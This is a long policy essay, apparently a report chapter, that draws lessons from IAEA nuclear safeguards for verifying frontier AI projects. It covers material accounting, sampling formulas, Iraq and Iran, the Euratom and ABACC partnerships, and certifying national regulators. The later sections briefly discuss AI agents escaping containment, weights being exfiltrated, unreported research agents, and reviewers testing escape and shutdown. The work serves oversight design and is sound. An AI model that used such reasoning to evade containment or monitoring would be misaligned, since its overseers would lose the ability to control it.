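Paragraph 31 guards against the opposite mistake by requiring the agency to make full use of the state's system and "avoid unnecessary duplication" of its work. Which duplication is necessary remains open to argument, since an independent measurement always repeats something. Paragraph 75 offers a practical compromise in which inspectors watch the plant's staff take samples and are given duplicates, so the plant samples only once and two laboratories can analyse the material.

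Paragraph 81 lists the criteria for deciding how many routine inspections a plant gets and how thorough they are, and these must include the effectiveness of the state's accounting system. That effectiveness includes how far the plant's operators are "functionally independent" of the system, how promptly the state reports, and how well its reports agree with the IAEA's own measurements. The last is particularly useful because the agency keeps statistics on the differences between what operators declare and what its inspectors measure, so it has years of data on how far to trust those declarations.

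The IAEA can increase routine inspections only up to a limit, even if the national system is bad. For a plant that handles plutonium, paragraph 80 caps yearly inspections at 30 × √E inspector-days, where E is the plant's stock or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is greater. For small plants, the cap is set at 450 days if the formula gives less. A plant with 400 kg can get up to 600 inspector-days and one with 1,600 kg up to 1,200, so four times the plutonium allows only twice the inspection. To go beyond the cap, the IAEA has to consult the state about a special inspection.

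### One accounting cycle

Before plutonium arrives at a plant that will make it into reactor fuel, the state sends the IAEA a description of the building and the plant's measuring procedures. The agency divides the plant into material balance areas, zones for which it can determine everything that enters and leaves. It can also send inspectors to confirm that the building matches the description. When the safeguards agreement comes into force, the state declares all the material that the agreement covers.

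The operator then records every receipt, shipment and loss, batch by batch, and keeps the records for at least five years. The state reports each month's changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month. The agency matches shipments from one place with receipts at another, so someone who falsifies a shipment at one plant may also have to falsify a receipt elsewhere.

The operator takes a physical inventory, typically once a year, by listing and measuring everything on hand. The state reports the result within 30 days. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records, count and weigh containers, take samples for analysis and check that the plant's instruments read correctly. Between visits, seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved or opened what the inspectors already checked. A plutonium plant gets as little as 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection, and the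 IAEA can make some of these visits unannounced.

The agency can now work out the material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

If the plant started with 200 kg, received 60 kg, shipped 50 kg and ended with 209.5 kg, then 0.5 kg is unaccounted for. In a store of sealed items this figure should be zero, and anything else needs investigating. In a plant that processes powders and liquids it is rarely zero, because measurements are imperfect and some material sticks to the pipes. In its technical conclusion, the IAEA therefore states how much material is unaccounted for in each area over a given period, with the limits of accuracy, and does not certify that anyone is honest.

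Measurement error can be large enough to hide the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives an expected uncertainty of 1 percent for the material balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant. If such a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium between inventories, the standard deviation is about 8 kg. That is also the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, the approximate amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. If the agency investigated only when the measured shortfall exceeded two standard deviations, it would detect a real loss of 8 kg about one time in six. It has to make up for this with seals, cameras and more frequent checks.

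The IAEA can act without proving diversion. Under paragraph 19, its Board of Governors, a group of member states, may find that the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. The Board can then report the state to the UN Security Council, but must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board.

### How many containers to check

A state can divert material from its own declared stock in two main ways. It can take material and let the loss appear as measurement error, in which case the material balance may or may not reveal it. Or it can leave the books unchanged and empty some containers, so that a can listed as holding 1 kg of plutonium holds none. The books then still balance, and an inspector will only find the loss by measuring one of the empty cans.

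Measuring every can would take too long, so inspectors choose a random sample. The IAEA calculates its size with this formula:

n = N(1 − b^(1/D))

Here n is the number of items to check, N is the number in the group, b is the accepted chance of missing a diversion, and D is the smallest number of falsified items that would yield the quantity the inspectors are worried about. If inspectors check a fraction f of the items, each falsified item has a chance of about 1 − f of escaping. The chance that all D escape is about (1 − f)^D. Setting this equal to b and solving for f gives the formula.

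Suppose a store has 200 cans, each with 1 kg of plutonium, and the goal quantity is 8 kg. Someone would have to empty at least eight cans to divert that much. For a 90 percent chance of detection, b is 0.1 and the formula gives 50.02, which rounds up to 51 cans. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the formula is an approximation. An exact calculation for this store gives a 90.5 percent chance with 50 checks. If even a single falsified can mattered, inspectors would need to check 180 for the same 90 percent chance.

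The IAEA commonly uses detection levels of 20, 50 and 90 percent. For the same 200 cans, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Falsified cans | 20% chance of detection | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 17 | 51 |
| 4 | 11 | 32 | 88 |
| 1 | 40 | 100 | 180 |

These figures assume that inspectors recognise a falsified can when they measure it. A thief might instead take 40 grams from each of the 200 cans, which also comes to 8 kg. Any sample would then include falsified cans, but the instrument would have to detect that 4 percent was missing. Inspectors therefore make quick, rough measurements of many containers to catch large removals, and more sensitive measurements of a random sample to catch small ones, as Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA has chosen a detection probability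 of 90 to 95 percent.

Inspectors need to check only a small sample because none of these cans holds enough material for a bomb on its own. A thief would have to falsify several records, and each false record adds to the risk of discovery.

### Iraq and the search for undeclared activity

A random sample of containers tests only the containers on the list. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared reactor fuel without finding a diversion. After the war, inspectors working under a UN Security Council resolution uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the research centre that IAEA inspectors had been visiting. Routine inspections gave them access only to agreed "strategic points", and they had not seen the other buildings.

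INFCIRC/153 covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state declares it, and allows special inspections when the state's information is inadequate. But the agency's inspectors had concentrated on checking whether declarations were correct and had done much less to establish whether they were complete.

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2 to check both. It could take some of the new measures under its existing powers, but others needed fresh consent from states, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol reports on items such as uranium mines and exports of specialised nuclear equipment, and allows inspectors into more places. The IAEA has said that states should have such a protocol in force if it is to ensure that they have no undeclared material or activities.

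For a state with both agreements, the IAEA can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. It first did so in 1999. To draw this conclusion, the agency must evaluate all the information it has and find no sign of anything wrong. This is a different kind of evidence from nuclear material accounts that balance. Its strength depends on how likely the agency would have been to notice a hidden plant, and no formula gives that probability.

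### Weak national systems and the dispute over judging whole states

The IAEA has repeatedly reported to member states that some countries have not set up the required nuclear accounting system, and that some national authorities lack legal powers, resources, technical skill or independence from the plants they oversee. The agency tries to improve the accounts it later has to verify by training national staff and publishing guidance, including its *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook*.

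Even a capable national authority can provide less independent evidence than it seems. In South Korea, national inspections usually adopted the results of the IAEA's on-site checks, although national rules called for an on-site inspection. If the IAEA then counted the national inspection as support for its own result, it would be counting the same measurement twice. A few regional inspectorates, such as Euratom and the Argentine-Brazilian agency, add their own measurements.

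Paragraph 81 suggests that a reviewer should inspect less in countries with better systems, but for years the IAEA mainly set inspections by the type of plant and material. Under its standard criteria, it assumed that any state might have the hidden capability to turn diverted material into a weapon. From the early 2000s it moved towards plans for individual states, an approach it named the "state-level concept" in 2004. The plans take account of six factors, including the technical capabilities of the national accounting system, the state's cooperation and the agency's past experience there. If the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion for a state, it can reduce inspections at some of that state's plants.

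Russia and several other governments objected after the IAEA's leadership reported on the concept in 2013. They worried that officials would treat states differently for political reasons, or based on intelligence from hostile governments. At the request of member states, the agency published a clarification, *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). The IAEA says that the six factors are objective and the list is closed, that states acquire no new obligations, and that it does not judge states' intentions when it analyses possible routes to a bomb.

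This answers some of the objections, but it is hard to see how anyone could assess the "nature and scope of cooperation" without some discretion. Yet treating every state the same would waste inspectors' time in countries where they were unlikely to find anything. An AI agency would have the same problem, with fewer countries and more at stake. If it visited American laboratories less often than Chinese ones because it had a higher opinion of CAISI's work, Beijing would probably call this bias, and the agency would have little past data to defend itself with.

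### Iran: a declaration without an inspection

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, a day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and the United States joined the attack. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent when the attack began. If all of it was enriched to 60 percent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg. The agency's report of 1 September 2026 still used this estimate because the IAEA could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

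*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that Iran had not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, in 2025, but the IAEA has never been able to inspect it (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The agency's only inspections in Iran in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026).

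The IAEA and Iran disagree about who is responsible for the disruption to monitoring. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran told the agency that discussions on monitoring could not proceed while it was under military threat (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect (state-run Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

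Iran's declaration of the Isfahan plant has some value because it lets the IAEA know where to request access. But the agency can't confirm what the plant contains without a visit. The system worked to the extent that the IAEA refused to draw a conclusion from the declaration alone, but the agency could not make Iran admit inspectors.

A similar gap in inspections would damage knowledge of an AI project more than knowledge of a nuclear programme. Uranium lasts, so if inspectors return they can measure whatever they find and try to reconstruct the missing months. An AI laboratory might have replaced its models several times in that period and deleted the logs. AI powers might also share Iran's fear of attack, since a full declaration to an international agency would include the locations of their most valuable data centres.

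### What an AI inspector could count

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks at 24 tools the IAEA uses to evaluate states and asks whether each could have an equivalent for AI models or computing hardware. She considers how technically difficult each equivalent would be, whether it needs cooperation between countries, who would want to use it, and how soon it could start. She takes no position on whether the world should have an "IAEA for AI".

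She discusses three of the tools in detail. The first is the IAEA's database of public information, which collects news, research papers, social media posts and other material twice a day for analysts to review. She rates an AI version as highly feasible because independent researchers could build one without permission from governments or developers. She gives a medium rating to voluntary reporting, in which developers would disclose information such as incidents and summaries of computing use. She gives the lowest rating to the equivalent of a physical inventory listing, a confidential report of all the chips, servers, storage and networking equipment in a data centre. This would need a central body with the power to demand it.

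Krawec rates how easy each tool would be to set up but does not test how well any of them would catch cheating. The tool she rates lowest is closest to the foundation of nuclear accounting, and the one she rates highest would miss most of what happens inside a laboratory. After Iraq, it would be unwise to rely on declarations alone, and Krawec recommends combining public information, voluntary disclosures and outside inspection so that reviewers can compare them.

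An inspector who had counted the chips could then try to account for their use by comparing the chip-hours available with those recorded. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 AI chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If recorded jobs, maintenance and idle time add up to 70 million, then 2 million chip-hours are unaccounted for. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, this is enough for about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the 10^26-operation threshold in California's SB 53. The gap would be too small for a training run of that size, but large enough for many small experiments or for unreported research agents. The inspector would also need to confirm that the chips recorded as idle were idle.

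Model weights and research tasks are worse candidates. Weights are somewhat like plutonium in that they are valuable and a developer can keep them in a known place, but someone can copy them without removing the original, so an inventory would show nothing missing. A regulator could instead count the research tasks that AI systems completed, which would be more directly relevant to self-improvement. But a task can be a five-minute bug fix or a month of work, and a developer could change the total by dividing the work differently.

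Random sampling could still help check records. A developer could commit to a set of logs that it could not later change, and then reveal a randomly chosen part of it. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) analyses audits of this kind. If each item has a 10 percent chance of selection, an audit has more than a 99 percent chance of picking at least one of fifty bad items, but only a 10 percent chance of picking a single bad one. Such an audit would be good at finding a company that routinely described AI work as human work. It would probably miss one false entry that concealed an important experiment, and it could not find work that the developer never logged.

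The nuclear formula requires a goal quantity, and AI has no agreed equivalent of 8 kg of plutonium. Nobody knows how much unreported computing or automated research would allow a dangerous advance, and the amount probably falls as methods improve. A cautious inspector might have to assume that one falsified record is enough, and would then have to check 180 of 200 items.

Some of the IAEA's legal arrangements would be easier to adopt. Under INFCIRC/153, the agency asks only for the minimum information it needs, and the state can insist that inspectors examine sensitive designs on its own premises. An AI agency could likewise read training code inside the laboratory without keeping a copy. States can also reject individual inspectors, which might reduce fears of spying, though the agency can refer repeated refusals to its Board.

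But the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have never accepted the full nuclear version of this model. INFCIRC/153 was written for states without nuclear weapons. In these two countries, the IAEA applies safeguards only to material or facilities that it selects from a list the government offers. Even under the full model, a state can take material out of safeguards for some military uses, such as submarine propulsion, without giving the IAEA classified knowledge of the activity. If an AI treaty had a similar exception, a government could move its most advanced self-improvement work into a military programme.

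### Why safety has no material balance

Plutonium accounting works because plutonium appears and disappears only through known physical processes, so whatever entered a plant must still be there, have left, or have changed in a way that physicists can calculate. An AI project's records have no comparable connection to its safety. A developer could hand over every log and account for every chip-hour, and its model might still behave badly in a situation nobody had tested.

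Accounts can support parts of a safety finding. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and reliable network records show that only 50 gigabytes left the data centre in a month, a full copy of the weights almost certainly did not leave through the network that month. But an agent might need to send only a few kilobytes to break into someone else's computer, so the same records would not show that the laboratory had contained it. Accounts would help even less in judging whether staff could stop a training run in an emergency, because that is not a quantity an inspector could add up.

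An international reviewer would therefore have to do more than audit the regulator's figures. It could itself try to break out of the contained environment, repeat some of the capability tests with different questions, and order a shutdown without warning. These would be independent observations of the kind that paragraph 7 requires, and the regulator's files would help the reviewer decide where to look. A successful escape would show that the regulator was wrong about containment. Ten failed attempts would be encouraging, but the reviewer couldn't state limits of accuracy for that result, as the IAEA does for a quantity of plutonium, because an eleventh method might work.

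This makes it harder to use a rule like paragraph 19, which lets the Board act when the agency cannot verify. If the rule were read strictly, every project would fail, because an AI agency could never verify that a project was safe. States would have to agree in advance on which tests the agency must run and what results would be good enough.

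## Sharing inspections with a regional regulator: Euratom and the Argentine-Brazilian agency

Testing containment and shutdown procedures at AI laboratories would take many skilled people, so an international agency might share the work with an inspectorate that several states run together. The IAEA shares nuclear inspections with two such inspectorates. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, inspects civilian nuclear plants in the European Union. The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) inspects plants in Brazil and Argentina, which once hid militarily useful nuclear work from each other. The IAEA relies on both inspectorates for part of the inspecting but draws its own conclusions.

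### The objection to Europeans inspecting themselves

Euratom was established in 1958 with the right to inspect its own members' plants. Sterling Cole, the American who first headed the IAEA, fought this bitterly. He thought self-inspection undermined his agency and would lead other regions to demand the same privilege. Fischer (2007), in *Nuclear Safeguards*, recalls that some American officials wanted IAEA safeguards on US nuclear exports to Western Europe, but lost to others who preferred Euratom's safeguards because these would strengthen European unity.

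The objection came back in the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Moscow worried above all about West Germany and did not want only West Germany's own partners to inspect it. Hughes (1967) reported in *Intelligence Note from Thomas L. Hughes to the Acting Secretary* that the Soviets still insisted that the treaty mention only the IAEA. West Germany and Italy did not want IAEA inspectors, some of whom might be Soviet citizens. Bunn (2006), who negotiated for the United States, writes in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* that the two countries were also unsure about giving up the right to acquire nuclear weapons someday.

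An American official suggested that Euratom's inspectors act like a firm's bookkeepers and the IAEA's like outside accountants who check the books from time to time. The Euratom governments could not agree on this. Two American and two Soviet diplomats in Geneva then worked out a text that neither capital had authorised, and each pair reported it home as the other side's draft. *Aide-Memoire to Commissioner Martino by Robert Schaetzel* (October 1967) told Euratom that the United States could accept a "Soviet" draft, possibly the same one, because it would let Euratom's members negotiate with the IAEA as a group.

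The final treaty allows states to conclude safeguards agreements "either individually or together with other States", without naming Euratom. Euratom's members, except France, signed in 1968 and 1969 but put off ratifying until they had negotiated terms they could accept. Bunn thinks this gave them considerable leverage. But Fischer points out that once the treaty was in force, the United States could not legally supply fuel for Belgian, Italian or West German reactors until those countries had ratified it and accepted IAEA safeguards.

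### The 1973 agreement and its duplicated work

Euratom and the IAEA signed their agreement in Brussels on 5 April 1973. The IAEA published it as *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany...* (1973), and most people call it INFCIRC/193. Euratom collects the plant operators' reports, keeps central accounts and sends the IAEA a monthly statement of changes. The IAEA verifies Euratom's findings as it would a national system's under INFCIRC/153.

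A protocol to the agreement sets out how the two inspectorates share inspections at a plant. IAEA inspectors attend some of Euratom's inspections and only observe when that is enough to achieve their purpose. They may do more during a visit only if this is "essential and urgent", the inspection would otherwise fail in its purpose, and nobody could have foreseen the need. The IAEA pays for any additional measurements its inspectors request. Its inspectors' rights are therefore narrower than a general power to repeat any measurement, although the parties can also agree in advance on work that the IAEA will do itself.

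Euratom also has to give the IAEA much of its evidence. Before an inspection, it tells the IAEA how many items its inspectors will check and what those items contain, so that the IAEA can decide whether to attend. Afterwards it hands over its working papers if IAEA inspectors were present and an inspection report if they were not. The two organisations normally take their samples together from the same randomly selected batches. INFCIRC/193 limits the IAEA's routine inspection effort at each plant, but only while Euratom keeps sending its reports and doing its share of the inspections.

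For almost two decades the inspectorates worked in one of two ways, depending on the plant. Under the "observation regime", IAEA inspectors watched Euratom's inspectors do the work. In "joint teams", they worked side by side. *Safeguards in the European Union*, by Thorstensen and Chitumbo, two IAEA officials, describes the duplication that resulted. One uranium fuel factory took 450 person-days of IAEA inspection a year, the equivalent of more than one inspector on site every day. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples in the Euratom countries and Euratom probably took at least as many, though about half the total would have been enough. Each organisation was also developing its own video surveillance system.

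### The New Partnership Approach

On 28 April 1992 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, and the European commissioner responsible for Euratom, António Cardoso e Cunha, agreed to replace both arrangements with the New Partnership Approach. Under its best-known rule, "one job, one person", a single inspector from either organisation would do a task, and the other organisation would satisfy itself about the result through quality control. The two organisations would plan inspections together and agree on procedures for each type of plant. They would also share instruments, laboratories, research and training, and use equipment in place of inspectors where possible.

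The largest group of major plants under the new rules consisted of 40 ordinary power reactors that did not use plutonium fuel. Each was to have one full inventory check a year and three shorter quarterly inspections, plus any needed when spent fuel left the site. A single inspector from either organisation could do a quarterly inspection. A Euratom inspector could install and remove the sealed cameras that the IAEA also relied on, and a device attached to each camera recorded where it had been. Staff from both organisations then reviewed the pictures together in Luxembourg.

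Blix told the IAEA's Board in June 1992 that members would accept a genuine partnership but not "a delegation of our safeguards tasks to our partners". The IAEA continued to decide what had to be done at each reactor to meet its own criteria, and it had access to the resulting information. Seals and tamper-resistant equipment protected the evidence when its inspectors were absent. An IAEA analyst could therefore look at a month of pictures and reach a different view from Euratom's.

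This is convincing for evidence that a camera or laboratory can preserve, but less so for evidence that depends on what an inspector notices. If a Euratom inspector overlooked an unexplained pipe, the IAEA might have nothing to review. Sharing instruments also exposes both inspectorates to the same faults, since someone who learned to fool a shared camera would fool them both.

The savings were large. Thorstensen and Chitumbo give these figures for IAEA inspection effort, in person-days a year:

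| Place | Old arrangements | New Partnership Approach |
|---|---|---|
| First plant making mixed uranium-plutonium fuel | about 650 | 330 |
| Second plant making mixed fuel | about 410 | 290 in 1993, with 150 expected later |
| Uranium fuel factory in Germany | 450 | 65 |
| All the Euratom states covered | about 3,000 | about 1,200 |

The three plants account for nearly half of the overall reduction. But the partnership did not cause the full 60 percent, because two other large facilities had shut down and the first plant in the table was not fully operating. Fischer says the number of IAEA inspections fell by nearly 25 percent. The two figures are compatible, since sending one inspector instead of three saves days without reducing the number of visits. The IAEA used some of the freed effort in the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union. These figures don't measure whether the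 IAEA became better or worse at catching a diversion. Thorstensen and Chitumbo considered verification as effective as before, but one of them ran the IAEA division responsible and the other headed a section in it.

Some complaints remained. Češarek, writing from a national regulator that deals with both inspectorates, notes in *Safeguards-Related Activities in Slovenia since 2000* that Euratom's definition of nuclear material includes certain ores that the IAEA's leaves out, a "disharmony" that he says adds complexity. Slovenia sends some declarations directly to the IAEA and others through the European Commission, while the Commission prepares a third set itself. He also finds it odd to count every gram of depleted uranium in industrial shielding. *Brazil as Litmus Test*, by Squassoni and Fite, reports that introducing new inspection technology at Euratom's uranium enrichment plants did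 not go particularly smoothly either. Still, the partnership has lasted. In 2016 Euratom's more than 130 inspectors carried out 1,167 inspections, about 60 percent of them jointly with the IAEA.

### How Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other

Euratom's members were already on friendly terms when they began inspecting each other, but Argentina and Brazil had been rivals. Squassoni and Fite report that José Sarney, a former Brazilian president, confirmed in 2005 that Brazil's military had once sought nuclear weapons to counter Argentina. Both countries criticized IAEA inspections as intrusive, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

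Relations between Argentina and Brazil improved during the 1980s, as civilian governments replaced military ones. In November 1990 the two countries declared a common nuclear policy, set up a shared accounting system and began reciprocal inspections, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. A treaty of July 1991 created ABACC to run the system. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025) describes the agency as the culmination of this reconciliation. The two governments had largely decided to stop competing before they let each other's inspectors in, which matters for anyone who wants to copy the arrangement.

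ABACC divides almost everything equally between Argentina and Brazil. Each country names two of the four members of its governing commission and supplies six of the twelve people in its secretariat. The two top posts alternate between the countries every year. Each government nominates its own inspectors, and the commission appoints them. Inspectors from each country visit the other's plants, so national loyalty, if it has any effect, should encourage them to inspect closely.

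ABACC's inspectors work for it part-time, on particular missions, and otherwise work in their own country's nuclear industry. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) presents this as an advantage, since people who run nuclear plants know what to look for. It could also encourage leniency, because an engineer who is strict abroad may expect foreign colleagues to retaliate when they inspect plants in the engineer's own country.

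In 2024 ABACC had 53 Brazilian and 47 Argentine inspectors. They carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and made 61 further visits to check the design of plants. They took 1,581 measurements with portable instruments and collected 49 samples of nuclear material. Although the two countries control ABACC equally, Brazil received 387 inspector-days and Argentina 156, partly because moving spent fuel at the Angra 2 power plant required inspectors almost continuously. Fifteen of the 17 unannounced inspections took place in Brazil. ABACC reports 119 inspections for 2025.

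If two neighbours inspect only each other, other countries may suspect that they have agreed to overlook each other's secrets. The IAEA also inspects, partly to address this suspicion. On 13 December 1991 Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement, which entered into force in March 1994. The IAEA's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil...* (1991) requires ABACC and the IAEA each to reach "its own independent conclusions". ABACC sends the IAEA the reports of all its inspections under the agreement. The two agencies take samples from the same randomly selected items and work jointly where feasible, but the IAEA must still make independent measurements.

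In the agreement, the IAEA also promises to treat ABACC no less favourably than it treats regional systems of comparable independence and technical effectiveness, which in practice means Euratom. Argentina and Brazil can therefore object if the IAEA trusts Euratom more, but they must show that their inspectorate is as good.

The four parties still use these arrangements. Their liaison committee held its 24th meeting in Rio de Janeiro on 3 November 2026. The main gap is in the search for hidden sites. When Squassoni and Fite wrote in 2005, neither Argentina nor Brazil had accepted the Additional Protocol that the IAEA introduced after Iraq. One Brazilian diplomat argued that an open democracy with a good record did not need it.

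### The screens at Resende

The agreement's hardest test came in 2004 at Resende, where Brazil was preparing to open a uranium enrichment plant. Such a plant feeds uranium gas through rows of fast-spinning centrifuges, which gradually raise the share of the isotope useful as fuel. With different settings or more passes, the same centrifuges could make material for a bomb. The Brazilian navy had designed the ones at Resende. Brazil said they were up to 30 percent more efficient than earlier equipment, and it did not want foreigners to see how they achieved this.

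When IAEA inspectors arrived in April, Brazilian officials kept them from seeing many of the components. According to the Arms Control Association, Brazil argued that inspectors could test the uranium entering and leaving the plant, as well as the surrounding area, and that visual inspection would let competitors steal its design. Critics replied that measuring the declared flows would not be enough. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil’s Nuclear Puzzle* pointed out that someone could connect the screened centrifuges to a hidden supply of uranium. That uranium would never pass the measuring points, so the declared accounts would still balance.

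In a statement published that April by EBC (2004), Brazil's public broadcaster, the foreign ministry said that ABACC had already accepted the proposed procedures, while Brazil was still negotiating with the IAEA. ABACC may have known the plant well enough to be satisfied sooner, or it may have found it hard to refuse one of the two governments that control it. In either case, the IAEA did not treat ABACC's acceptance as settling the matter.

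As a compromise, Brazil showed inspectors the centrifuges' pipes and valves in October but kept other components behind panels. This addressed the critics' concern fairly directly, because a hidden supply of uranium would need a pipe. Inspectors returned in November, and the IAEA then announced an agreement in principle. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said the deal would allow "credible inspections" while protecting commercial secrets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005).

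As Squassoni and Fite understood the terms, Brazil could cover the sensitive parts in the plant's first module but had to redesign the casings for later ones. The IAEA also planned extra seals and surveillance where uranium gas enters and leaves the machines. Brazil inaugurated the plant in May 2006 (Morrison, *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*). Relations seem to have recovered, since six ABACC inspectors and six from the IAEA trained together in December 2025, partly at Resende (ABACC 2025).

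A similar bargain might work for one part of an AI inspection. To check whether agents can reach the internet, an inspector could trace every cable and wireless link that leaves a data centre while the developer kept its training code and chip layout out of view. With pipes, the inspector only has to establish whether they exist, but an agent might misuse a connection that the inspector has seen and approved. The inspector would therefore also need to examine the software that controls the connection, which the developer may also regard as secret.

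### Why the IAEA could rely on these partners

Both inspectorates answer to more than one government, which makes it harder for any one government to hide a bad result. How well this works depends on how much the governments' interests differ. The Soviet Union gave little weight to the number of countries in Euratom because it saw them all as part of the opposing camp. An Argentine inspector in Brazil had a more obvious reason to be thorough, because the two countries had been rivals.

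To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a mixed team of inspectors from three states examines a project that has broken a rule, and each inspector would keep quiet about it 30 percent of the time. If they decide independently and any of them can report to the international body, the chance that all three stay silent is about 3 percent. If their governments agree on a common position first, the chance goes back up to 30 percent. But letting every inspector object also makes false objections more common. If each would wrongly object to a sound project 10 percent of the time, at least one would object in 27 percent of cases. An objection should therefore lead to a second test, and only a failed second test should stop the project.

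Access to the underlying evidence was just as important. The IAEA could compare Euratom's and ABACC's working records with its own measurements over many years, and so learn how reliable its partners were. An AI agency would likewise need the full logs of a test, including the failed attempts. It could not check a national regulator's finding from a two-page certificate that an AI laboratory had passed.

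Repeating a test is in one respect easier for AI than for plutonium. A developer could keep a dated copy of the model with its tools and test environment, and a second team could rerun the test on the developer's premises months later, even if the developer had since replaced the model. But a model may behave differently from one run to the next, so a different result would not prove that the first team was careless. The inspectors would need enough runs to separate chance from error. They also could not preserve everything that matters for containment, such as how staff behaved on the day of the first test.

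### A joint inspectorate for AI

The European Union already has some of the institutions that regional AI inspections would need. The European Commission runs Euratom's inspections, and its AI Office supervises the most capable general-purpose models. But Schwab and colleagues list the EU among the places with no frontier developer. A European inspectorate could examine models sold in Europe, but it would have few advanced self-improvement projects there to inspect.

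A joint inspectorate would therefore need the United States or China as a member. The United States could form one with Britain, Japan and a few other allies, which would avoid many duplicate reviews. This would resemble Euratom, with China in the Soviet Union's position in the 1960s, and China could reasonably object that allies were inspecting each other. The remedy in Europe was to add outside inspectors, including some from unfriendly countries, but American laboratories would probably resist Chinese inspectors as firmly as West Germany resisted Soviet ones.

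Shared inspections also take a long time to arrange. The first American draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from August 1965. Euratom and the IAEA reached agreement nearly eight years later and took another nineteen to stop duplicating each other's work. This delay was tolerable because power reactors changed slowly and inspectors could follow the same yearly routine at dozens of similar plants. An AI inspectorate would examine a few unusual laboratories, each of which might reorganise its research every few months.

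The ABACC version would have American inspectors examine Chinese projects and Chinese inspectors examine American ones. Equal numbers of officials from each country would run it, and an international body would check both. The inspectors would have a strong motive to find violations. Staffing would be harder than in South America, because ABACC borrows engineers from the nuclear industry, whereas engineers on loan from an AI company would be inspecting a direct competitor and could bring useful ideas back to their employer without copying any files. The inspectorate would probably have to hire permanent staff and bar them from returning to a developer for some years, which would deter many of the best candidates.

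Argentina and Brazil also had less to lose than the United States and China do. They were giving up weapons programmes that neither had completed, and each wanted proof that the other was doing the same. The United States and China are still competing in AI, and both expect large economic and military benefits from staying ahead. Reciprocal inspection could help them check limits they had already decided to accept, but ABACC's history gives little reason to think it would persuade them to accept those limits.

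## The case for auditing regulators instead of projects

If neither the United States nor China will let the other's inspectors into its AI laboratories, an international body might instead examine each country's regulator, certify the sound ones and leave the review of individual projects to them. Its auditors would read each regulator's files, interview its staff and check its legal powers, but they would seldom need to see a developer's training code.

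### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a new body, the International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify whole countries and leave individual companies and their projects to national regulators. To be certified, a country would have to write the IAIO's minimum standards into its own law and show that it could reliably enforce them.

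The proposed standards would require three kinds of licence. A developer would need the first to build or release a model trained with more than, for example, 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. It would first have to tell the regulator about its data, hardware and training methods. The developer would also need a licence as a company, which would depend on its security and past compliance. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The regulator would also need the technical means to check that a project ran on the hardware its developer had named.

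Certified states would enforce the system through trade. They would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. A certified state would keep access to these markets and get help building up its regulator. A small state could also ask the IAIO to monitor its companies for it. Work confined to a laboratory never passes through customs, but a country that mishandled it would risk its trade in all its other AI products.

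Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade bans a condition of certification. Normally, each government would prefer to leave the punishment of a cheat to others, but if every member's law already contains the ban, governments have to make an effort to avoid enforcing it. They acknowledge that a few important markets could leave and set off a wave of departures. That seems quite likely for AI, because the countries with the most dangerous projects also make the products that others least want to give up. For example, few governments would cut themselves off from American models and chips because CAISI was understaffed.

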